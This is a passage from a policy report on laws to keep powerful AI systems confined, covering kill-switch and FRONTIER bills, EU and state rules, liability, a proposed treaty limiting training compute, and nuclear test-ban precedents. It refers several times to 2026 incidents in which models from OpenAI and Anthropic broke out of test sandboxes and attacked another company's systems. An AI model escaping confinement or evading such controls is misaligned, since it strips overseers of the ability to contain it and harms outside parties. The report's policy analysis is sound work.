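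An off switch is still worth having because it limits how long damage continues, and it is cheap for a company that runs its models on its own servers. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors can't. That may be true of an off switch, but permanent confinement would take away the product those customers want.

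*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but the bill probably would not have covered that attack. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which another company's servers are not. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could easily argue that the exclusion still applied. A containment law should cover tests, since that is when developers most often mean to keep a system confined.

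In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills expire. If that fails, he can reintroduce it from a stronger position, because House Democrats will hold the majority and have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

### What $20 million a day would deter

Under the bill, a company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. Other violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year.

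Whether that deters a company depends on the chance of detection and the gain from disobeying. Detection would be close to certain for an emergency order, because officials would have to verify that the company had obeyed. The gain is harder to estimate. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, so the maximum fine is about 11% of its revenue. If Anthropic had to shut everything down, it would still owe most of its data centre rent and wages, so it would lose far more than 11 cents for each dollar of lost sales. Paying the fine would therefore be cheaper than obeying.

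Anthropic might still obey the order. The department could ask the Attorney General to sue, and executives who ignored a court's order could be held in contempt. Most orders would also be narrower than a total shutdown, and the fine alone could deter a company from keeping one dangerous feature running if that feature earned less than $20 million a day. The fine would ruin the smallest company the bill covers, with revenue of about $1.4 million a day.

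The same fine would do much less to enforce confinement, because breaches are harder to detect. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's present sales could increase them by a fifth by secretly connecting a system to the outside world, and that this was worth $37 million a day after costs. If inspectors caught one breach in ten, the fine would have to exceed $370 million a day to deter this, which is twice Anthropic's daily revenue.

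The bill also excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a faulty off switch. Under a containment law, the same rule could excuse a company that mistakenly left a sandbox connected to the internet for months, then fixed it within a week of discovering the mistake.

### Laws that already apply

The EU's AI Act has the strictest duties now in force. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaching them a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter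 rate for a full year, the total would be roughly $68 billion and the maximum fine about $2 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which would threaten the developer's European sales.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Its signatories agree to assess dangers such as loss of control before they release a model, and to release it only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The code's security measures include sandboxes to stop a model from copying out its own weights. This is the closest current law comes to a containment requirement, but it mostly aims to keep the weights inside the company, and an agent can take actions outside the company, such as sending emails, while its weights stay where they are.

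California tried a broader approach in 2024 with SB 1047. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns* (2024) reports that the bill would have required safety tests for many of the most expensive models and a method for turning them off. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, makes the biggest developers disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). SB 53 does not require an off switch.

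California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, makes voluntary limits slightly more binding by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company wrote offline testing into its framework, California could fine it for skipping the tests. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The company could also remove the commitment from its framework and publish its reasons.

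The law also defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so a model's break-in to another company's computers would not normally qualify on that ground if no one was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced that ban with disclosure rules much like California's.

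A federal executive order of June 2026 provides for government review of models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. In the same month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government also imposed mandatory export controls on Anthropic's models. Export law was not designed for this, and Lieu's office called its use awkward, but it worked within days and needed no new statute.

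### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than any of these American laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. A large developer would have to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. The framework would have to meet federal minimum requirements, and an outside auditor would check each year that the company was following it. Government-licensed evaluators would also assess the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years.

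This bill treats any loss of control as an incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would be more likely than SB 53 to cover a repeat of what happened in July 2026. According to BillTrack50, the Commerce Department could also suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The department could presumably use that power to force an individual model back into a sandbox.

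However, the bill does not make confinement the default. It considers safeguards adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could justify connecting a fairly dangerous agent by pointing to its benefits to customers. The bill also covers only models above a computing threshold, which starts at 10²⁶ operations and which officials may raise but not lower. As better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, more dangerous models will fall below the threshold.

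Anthropic has asked for tough rules and resisted some of them. In June, it called on Congress to require independent safety tests and give the government legal authority to block dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model.

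In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) credits the draft bill for its provisions on company security and containment failures but thinks its weaknesses matter more. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

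Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. His company had good reason to worry after its treatment by the Pentagon. But he agreed that the standard for using the power must not be so high that nobody ever uses it, and he promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government must be able to take a model down before arguing about it. For confinement, he is surely right that the shutdown should come first, because otherwise a system would stay connected for the two weeks a judge might take to decide. A short order that expired unless a court renewed it would meet most of Cimino's concern.

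| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Containment, reporting or neither? | Before or after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; signing the code is optional | Reporting and risk reduction; the code includes sandboxes to protect weights | Both |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Reporting | Both |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Reporting | Both |
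| June 2026 executive order | Issued | Neither; voluntary review | Before |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Reporting, plus an off switch | After |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed | Reporting, as its title indicates | After |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee; sponsors are revising it | Reporting and audits; emergency orders could impose containment | Both |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Reporting and evaluation, with provisions for containment failures | Both |

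### Making developers pay for the harm

Lawmakers could also make developers pay for any harm their systems cause, without defining what counts as a sandbox. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm even if it was careful. American courts already apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

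Suppose connecting a system would earn a developer $20 million but do an expected $30 million of harm to other people. The developer will keep the system confined if it expects to pay for the harm, and connect it otherwise. The regulator doesn't need inspectors at the company, because victims have their own reasons to find out who harmed them. Strict liability also allows useful connections, since a developer can still make any that earn more than the harm they are likely to cause.

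Liability is a limited deterrent because a company can lose only what it owns. If a company worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It gets worse as the disaster gets bigger, so liability works much better for small losses, such as refunds paid in error, than for the dangers that led people to propose confinement. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no working court to hear the claim.

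The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around this. When an AI system does modest harm that could easily have been catastrophic, a court would award extra damages to reflect the disaster narrowly avoided. The developer would pay while it still had money. The Hugging Face attack looks like the kind of case he has in mind. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and two juries' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand.

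Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial stake in containment. An insurer that covered escapes from a sandbox would want to inspect the sandbox, and it could charge less if the sandbox were physically disconnected from outside networks. A developer that could not find an insurer could not operate, so insurance would work much like a permit from a private company.

Nuclear power shows that a law can require operators to carry insurance, but that the insurance may cover only a fraction of the damage from a severe accident. American operators must carry $500 million of insurance for each power plant site and pay into a shared fund after a serious accident, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Above that sum, the operators' liability ends and Congress decides how to respond. The Fukushima accident in Japan cost well over $100 billion. Insurers also have decades of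 records on reactors but very few on AI agents, and in late 2025 some American insurers sought permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. If no insurer would sell AI coverage, a law requiring it would amount to a ban.

The European Union's revised product liability rules will extend strict liability to software, including AI systems, sold from December 9, 2026. A victim will have to show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Only individuals can claim under these rules, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to use another law.

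### Moving the company or changing the law

A developer that dislikes a law can move to a place that doesn't have it. In December 2016, California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 self-driving cars that Uber was running in San Francisco without a test permit. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them and required no such permit. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

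The EU's rules apply to anyone who offers a model in Europe, so a developer that moved from San Francisco to Dubai would still have to obey them or give up its European customers. This approach works for released products but not well for confinement during development, because an unreleased model has no customers to lose. A company could run its riskiest tests in a data centre abroad and bring home only the finished model. A country could refuse to admit any model whose developer can't show where and how it ran the tests, but it would have to rely on records from data centres it has no right to enter.

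A company may find it cheaper to change a law than to move. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) said it preferred federal rules but argued that AI would not wait for Washington to agree. A year later, the company's leaked draft would have overridden parts of that law and similar ones in New York and Illinois. Wanting a single national rule is reasonable, since fifty sets of tests would waste effort, but a weak one would block stricter state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), said that an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act turned the states' minimum requirements into a maximum. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered that version the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but still worse than nothing because of its effect on state laws. Trahan's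 office has since said that stricter state laws would survive, though by late November it had not published new bill text.

AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The industry is divided, and Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. But legislators who propose a containment duty now know that a well-funded group might campaign against them.

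Companies can still have influence after a law passes. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would help by letting the government revoke an evaluator's licence. Assigning evaluators to companies would help more, because an evaluator would gain nothing by pleasing the company it was checking.

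### A containment duty in plain words

A binding duty would have to settle at least the following points. The numbers are only illustrations.

1. **Who must obey.** Any developer that has spent more than $100 million on the computing for one model, whether or not it sells the model.
2. **When the duty starts.** Before the model first runs with tools, including during training and tests.
3. **Where the boundary runs.** The developer lists the machines inside the sandbox. Everything else counts as outside, including the rest of its own network.
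4. **What may cross.** Until the regulator approves more, only answers that a named person reads before anyone acts on them.
5. **How a system gets out.** The developer applies for a particular level of connection and submits evidence for it. An evaluator chosen by the regulator reviews the evidence within 60 days. If nobody decides in time, the answer is no.
6. **What records to keep.** A complete log of what crosses the boundary, which the developer cannot alter and somebody actually checks.
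7. **What to report.** Every unapproved connection within 72 hours, even if it happened in a test and did no harm.
8. **Emergencies.** The regulator can order a system disconnected at once. The order lapses after 14 days unless a court extends it.
9. **Penalties.** A fine set as a share of revenue, and no new connections for a developer that hides a breach.
10. **Copies.** Nobody publishes a model's weights without approval for every level, since users can connect the copies however they like.
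11. **Government use.** The same rules for agencies and their suppliers, with any exemption written into the law.

This draft requires testing before release. To make confinement permanent, legislators would have to delete the fifth point, which would also stop developers from selling most of their products. Even as written, the fifth point would cause the longest argument, because refusal by default means a company could be kept from releasing a system only because the regulator was slow or understaffed. If approval were the default instead, everyone else would be exposed to systems the regulator hadn't finished reviewing, and a developer could win approval by sending more evidence than the staff could read in 60 days.

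The government itself would resist the final point. The FRONTIER Act excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so an agent that its developer had to confine during civilian work might not have to be confined on a military network.

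## Bans on developing the systems

A containment duty requires a regulator to watch every connection of every powerful system for as long as the system exists. Some researchers think nobody can do that reliably, and conclude that companies and governments should not build the most capable systems until someone knows how to make them safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who played the confined AI in the role-playing games, now makes this case with Nate Soares in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the book's website, gives two reasons for abandoning confinement. The first is that people would want a confined superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to invent new technology, but could not check that an invention did only what they had asked for. The second is that developers are "making every effort to hook their AIs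 to the internet". The second reason is hard to dispute, but the first is weaker where people can check the result, as they can with a computer-checked proof.

### Four proposals

On October 22, 2025, the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, adds five Nobel laureates and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. More than 71,000 people have signed.

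A statement like this is easier to sign than to enforce. It does not specify who would judge the scientific consensus or what would happen to a country that ignored the ban. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the statement counterproductive and said any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", according to *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that countries first pass laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from undoing those laws, while scientists worked out how to build powerful AI that people can control.

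*Note 1* (2024), a critique of the plan, lists four conditions for the first phase. Nobody may build AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, or AI whose abilities have no known bounds, and no system may reach a superhuman level at general tasks. The condition on breaking out resembles confinement but applies earlier, because it forbids building any system that a sandbox might fail to hold. A developer would struggle to obey it, since the surest way to learn whether a system can break out is to build and test it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that they had already built systems that could.

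*Note 1* considers that condition reasonable but objects to the ban on AI that improves AI. The plan would let an AI system correct a programmer's typos but not play a "major role" in AI research, and much ordinary programming falls between the two. The objection is stronger now that developers rely on agents for much of their research.

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty of fifteen articles for the United States and China, which other countries would then join. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the treaty limits the amount of computation:

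- Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers must submit their code and data for review and use only approved techniques. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, though the treaty body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
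- Nobody may spend more than 10²³ operations on further training of a model that already exists.

The ceiling is a tenth of the training compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025, and the ban would still allow people to use them.

The treaty would also require governments to register chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility under continuous inspection. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could also require slow cables between the chips. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster links than running one, so slow cables would hamper training but still allow a chatbot service to run.

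The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as other sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or a very dense power supply.

The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, give workers a share in the gains from AI and prevent it from displacing them. New data centres could not raise household electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to provide union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them.

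Officials could enforce the moratorium fairly easily, since satellites can reliably find data centres half the size of its 20-megawatt threshold. But companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have and connect those models to anything. The bill matters for confinement mainly because of the approval condition, which would let the government demand sandbox tests before release. The conditions on wages and electricity bills may win over unions and neighbours, but they could also keep the moratorium in place for reasons unrelated to the danger.

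| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| A Narrow Path | AI that can escape, improve AI, or become generally superhuman | The first phase is meant to last 20 years |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, and research that would make them unnecessary | Possible conditions include years of success in AI safety research |
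| Data-centre bill | New and upgraded AI data centres | Laws on product approval, workers and data centres |

### Counting the chips

MIRI's treaty is the easiest of these proposals to test because its central limit is numerical. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are before they could check compliance with that limit.

New chips are easier to monitor because so few factories make them. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants support the TSMC process behind most AI chips, and those plants depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. TSMC is based in Taiwan, whose disputed status complicates inspections. But Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the nuclear treaty, and it could accept chip inspections in the same way. A growing Chinese chip industry would be harder to monitor, since inspectors would need Beijing's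 consent to enter its factories.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The draft gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but its own appendix is less optimistic:

| Size of cluster, in H100s | When authorities should have found it | Time it needs to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | About a day or less |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days or less |
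| More than 100 | Day 100 | 4 months or less |
| More than 16 | Year 2 | 2 years or less |

Small sites are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. Someone who hid 1,000 of them could break the treaty's limit in under two weeks, possibly before inspectors noticed.

A breach of that size might not be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous. The same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the FRONTIER Act would start to apply. The low limit therefore gives inspectors time to find hidden chips, unless someone discovers a way to train with much less computation.

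### Better algorithms

Developers keep discovering cheaper ways. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If a model needs C operations today, it will need C/3ᵗ after *t* years. Here is what that does to a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations, the most the treaty allows:

| Years of progress | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
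|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

A few months later, training the model would take fewer than 10²² operations, and anyone could do it without telling an inspector. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

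A treaty body could respond by lowering the limit. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes giving an international agency that power. But each reduction would bring more computers under inspection, eventually including those that people keep at home. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

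The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid or control research too, including work on more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. This is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because researchers can develop ideas without a data centre. Scher and colleagues respond that few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff in 2025, so the two governments could interview many of them, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. They acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed.

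### Who would join, and who would punish a violator

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Nearly every country with chips would therefore have to join the treaty, which lets members buy and use AI chips under inspection and denies chips to outsiders. This gives most countries a strong incentive to join, since few could make their own chips, but the incentive is weak for a country with its own chip factories.

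A council of the United States and China would run the treaty and decide by consensus. Member countries could ask it to inspect a suspicious site, and the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and the draft makes no exception for a council member under suspicion, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which the treaty expects both to use anyway.

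Members would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans against a violator. If those failed, or if there were no time for them, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack or bomb the data centre. That member would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and other members would agree not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards.

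This threat is credible against a small state but much less so against the United States and China, the two countries most able to break the treaty, because both have nuclear weapons and an American airstrike on a Chinese data centre could start a war. The threat will not deter leaders who doubt it, and if they do believe it, a false alarm could be as dangerous as a real breach.

Scher and colleagues mention a gentler option, in which installed switches let each country permanently disable the other's chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a related "Compute Pause Button", which could include hardware that needs authorisation to run large clusters beyond a set limit. Either could stop a violation without bombing. However, a country would also give its rival a way to shut down hospitals' and banks' AI systems during an unrelated dispute.

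### Koonin's case against limits on development

Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, thinks a comprehensive treaty is futile. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but he sees three obstacles to limiting its development worldwide.

A ban on developing AI systems would be harder to verify than a ban on nuclear or biological weapons. Nuclear inspectors can look for reactors, enrichment plants and uranium, and even a biological weapons programme has to obtain dangerous DNA or run trials. An AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy quickly, and a training run on rented computers can look the same from outside as other heavy computing, such as weather forecasting.

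Koonin also argues that states keep agreements only while doing so requires little sacrifice, citing the gap between climate pledges and emissions. He expects the temptation to cheat to be stronger with AI because it brings military power as well as wealth. Democracies would comply openly, while authoritarian states could sign and continue development in secret.

His third obstacle is that AI does so much good. A country that gave up nuclear weapons gave up a means of mass destruction, but one that gave up better AI would also give up better cancer diagnosis and higher crop yields. He doubts that any government could hold out for long against the doctors and farmers who wanted them.

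Koonin would instead require American developers to keep detailed safety records for the government. He would also strengthen defences against AI attacks and preserve the American lead. He supports treaties on a few narrow dangers, such as AI that designs biological weapons. In a separate paper for the same institution, the historian Niall Ferguson argues for a US-China détente based on AI arms control.

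Scher and colleagues wrote before Koonin, but they answer much of his argument. Their treaty would let inspectors examine the code inside data centres, so it would matter less that a training run looks like a weather forecast from outside. Frontier training also takes thousands of specialised chips, which rules out the bedroom laboratory Koonin describes. He is right about small training runs and copied models, and his argument will get stronger if algorithms keep improving.

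Whether a ban serves a state's self-interest is disputed, and the answer depends on what its leaders believe. If they think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its builders, they have no reason to build it in secret, and the situation is again an assurance game. Koonin treats advanced AI as a source of national power and says little about the risk that its owner could lose control of it. In Scher and colleagues' view, an American lead would not help, because an uncontrollable system is equally dangerous whoever builds it.

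They concede that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that political will is often missing until a crisis or near miss suddenly produces it. The containment failures of July 2026 were a mild test of this theory. A petition and several bills followed, but no agreement to limit training.

The treaty would let people keep using existing models and would allow specialised AI for medicine, driving and science. A hospital could keep its diagnostic software and probably improve it, but would have to do without the next general-purpose model. Doctors would therefore still have some reason to complain, though less than Koonin suggests.

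### Would A Narrow Path work in China?

Koonin says little about how an agreement would break down inside an authoritarian state. A critic who tested *A Narrow Path* against China's political incentives found four points where an agreement might fail.

The plan relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians and can shut down a training run or dissolve a company. But Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and face pressure from ministries and favoured firms. They might overlook a small breach at first and later help hide a large one. The critic suggests copying the oversight of China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside competent agencies that are not politically independent.

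Local officials are another weak point, because Beijing rewards them for growth and investment. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A city that depended on an AI company could protect it in the same way.

Companies could also evade the rules. For example, a company could train several models that each stay below the licensing threshold and then combine them, while its internal review board approved the paperwork. Such boards are often weak in China, according to the critic, but a company in any country might try this kind of evasion.

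The critic expects the national government's own incentives to be the biggest challenge. China has reason to comply while it needs foreign chips and markets, but it loses less by leaving the treaty once it can make enough advanced chips. The critic therefore wants the treaty to offer lasting rewards from the start, including a share of the profits from any safe and very powerful AI.

Most of this evidence comes from other industries, so it shows how enforcement could fail, not how likely that is. The critic does not rule out an agreement with China. The United States and the leading AI companies may currently be the larger obstacle. American politicians also compete for investment, and a governor who had just attracted a large data centre might be just as reluctant to let inspectors close it.

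### Is a ban easier than confinement?

To verify a ban, inspectors have to show that there is no hidden cluster or secret training run anywhere in the world. Confinement lets developers build the system, but inspectors then need continuous proof that it is isolated.

The ban is easier to check, at least for large models, because a long training run on thousands of chips is harder to hide than a new connection. Scher and colleagues also think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

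This advantage shrinks the longer governments wait. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to help much with building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Anthropic's November 2026 filing suggests that its future models may be capable enough. If governments adopt a ban after such models exist, inspectors will have to monitor what the models do as well as count chips, so they will face the main difficulty of confinement in addition to those of the ban.

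Sandbox testing before release is easier to agree on than a ban on development, because it delays a product instead of forbidding it and one country can start alone. A ban needs far more trust. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, a blog post from June 2026, argues that the collective action needed for any real solution "just isn't possible right now". MIRI's own plan starts with small steps, such as a promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, then adds secure channels between officials and notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September resembles one of those early steps.

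Permanent confinement might be even harder to agree on than a ban. MIRI's treaty would let companies keep selling agents built on their existing models, while permanent confinement would take those agents off the market. Developers might therefore fight confinement harder, although their investors are also paying for their next models, which a ban would block.

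## How earlier rules that kept a technology in the laboratory have held

Nuclear-armed states have replaced test explosions with computer simulations. Biologists agreed to keep genetically altered organisms in sealed laboratories. Climate scientists mostly use computer models to study solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Each of these restrictions has lasted for years, often without a binding law.

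### Nuclear explosions

Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They kept testing underground, so they gave up little military progress.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, a doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, recounts that the negotiators in Geneva needed consensus and failed to reach it. The UN General Assembly then adopted the text by a vote. This bypassed the veto, but opposition can still keep the treaty from taking effect, because 44 named states must ratify it first and nine have not. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and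 Alvira, 2026) lists six that have signed but not ratified (China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States) and three that have not signed (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but the major powers have behaved much as if it had. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. China was the last of the five officially recognised nuclear powers to stop testing, in July 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. In October 2026 the Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, said that no state was openly violating the ban.

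Simulation made it much easier for the United States to stop testing nuclear weapons. In *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, Clinton (1995) accepted a complete ban after the heads of the weapons laboratories assured him that they could maintain the warheads without exploding any. Their stockpile stewardship programme combines computer models with laboratory experiments and inspections of ageing warheads. Some of the experiments use plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the test-ban treaty allows these.

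Clinton also said he would be prepared to resume testing if his advisers could no longer vouch for a critical type of weapon. The conditions he attached, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, require the country to remain able to test. The government must be ready to carry out a simple test within 36 months, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*.

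The United States helped France make the same change. France had wanted the treaty to permit small explosions, but signalled in August 1995 that it would accept a complete ban. The next day an American official said in a briefing that the two countries would continue a cooperation programme that gave France access to some stewardship technology (White House, 1995).

Replacing nuclear tests with simulation is expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports U.S. spending of $3.31 billion on stockpile research in fiscal year 2026 and a request for $4.57 billion in 2027. Some of that money pays for designing new weapons, which the government might do anyway. But a confinement rule that cut Anthropic's revenue by just 5% would cost the company about as much as the 2026 figure, at its third-quarter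 sales rate.

#### Who would notice a test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network that detects shocks in the ground, oceans and air and samples the air for radioactive particles. In February 2026, 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified and operating. According to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and it detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

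Smaller explosions are harder to identify. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret test at its Lop Nur site on June 22, 2020, and of muffling it in a large underground chamber. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but said they were too weak for these data alone to show the cause. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive either way. China denies the accusation. Inspectors could visit the site if the treaty were in force, though after six years they might find little.

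Both problems have prompted some practical work. In September 2026 the agency that maintains American warheads set off a conventional explosion underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The Trump administration is also seeking reciprocal nuclear site visits with China, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026).

#### Pressure to test again

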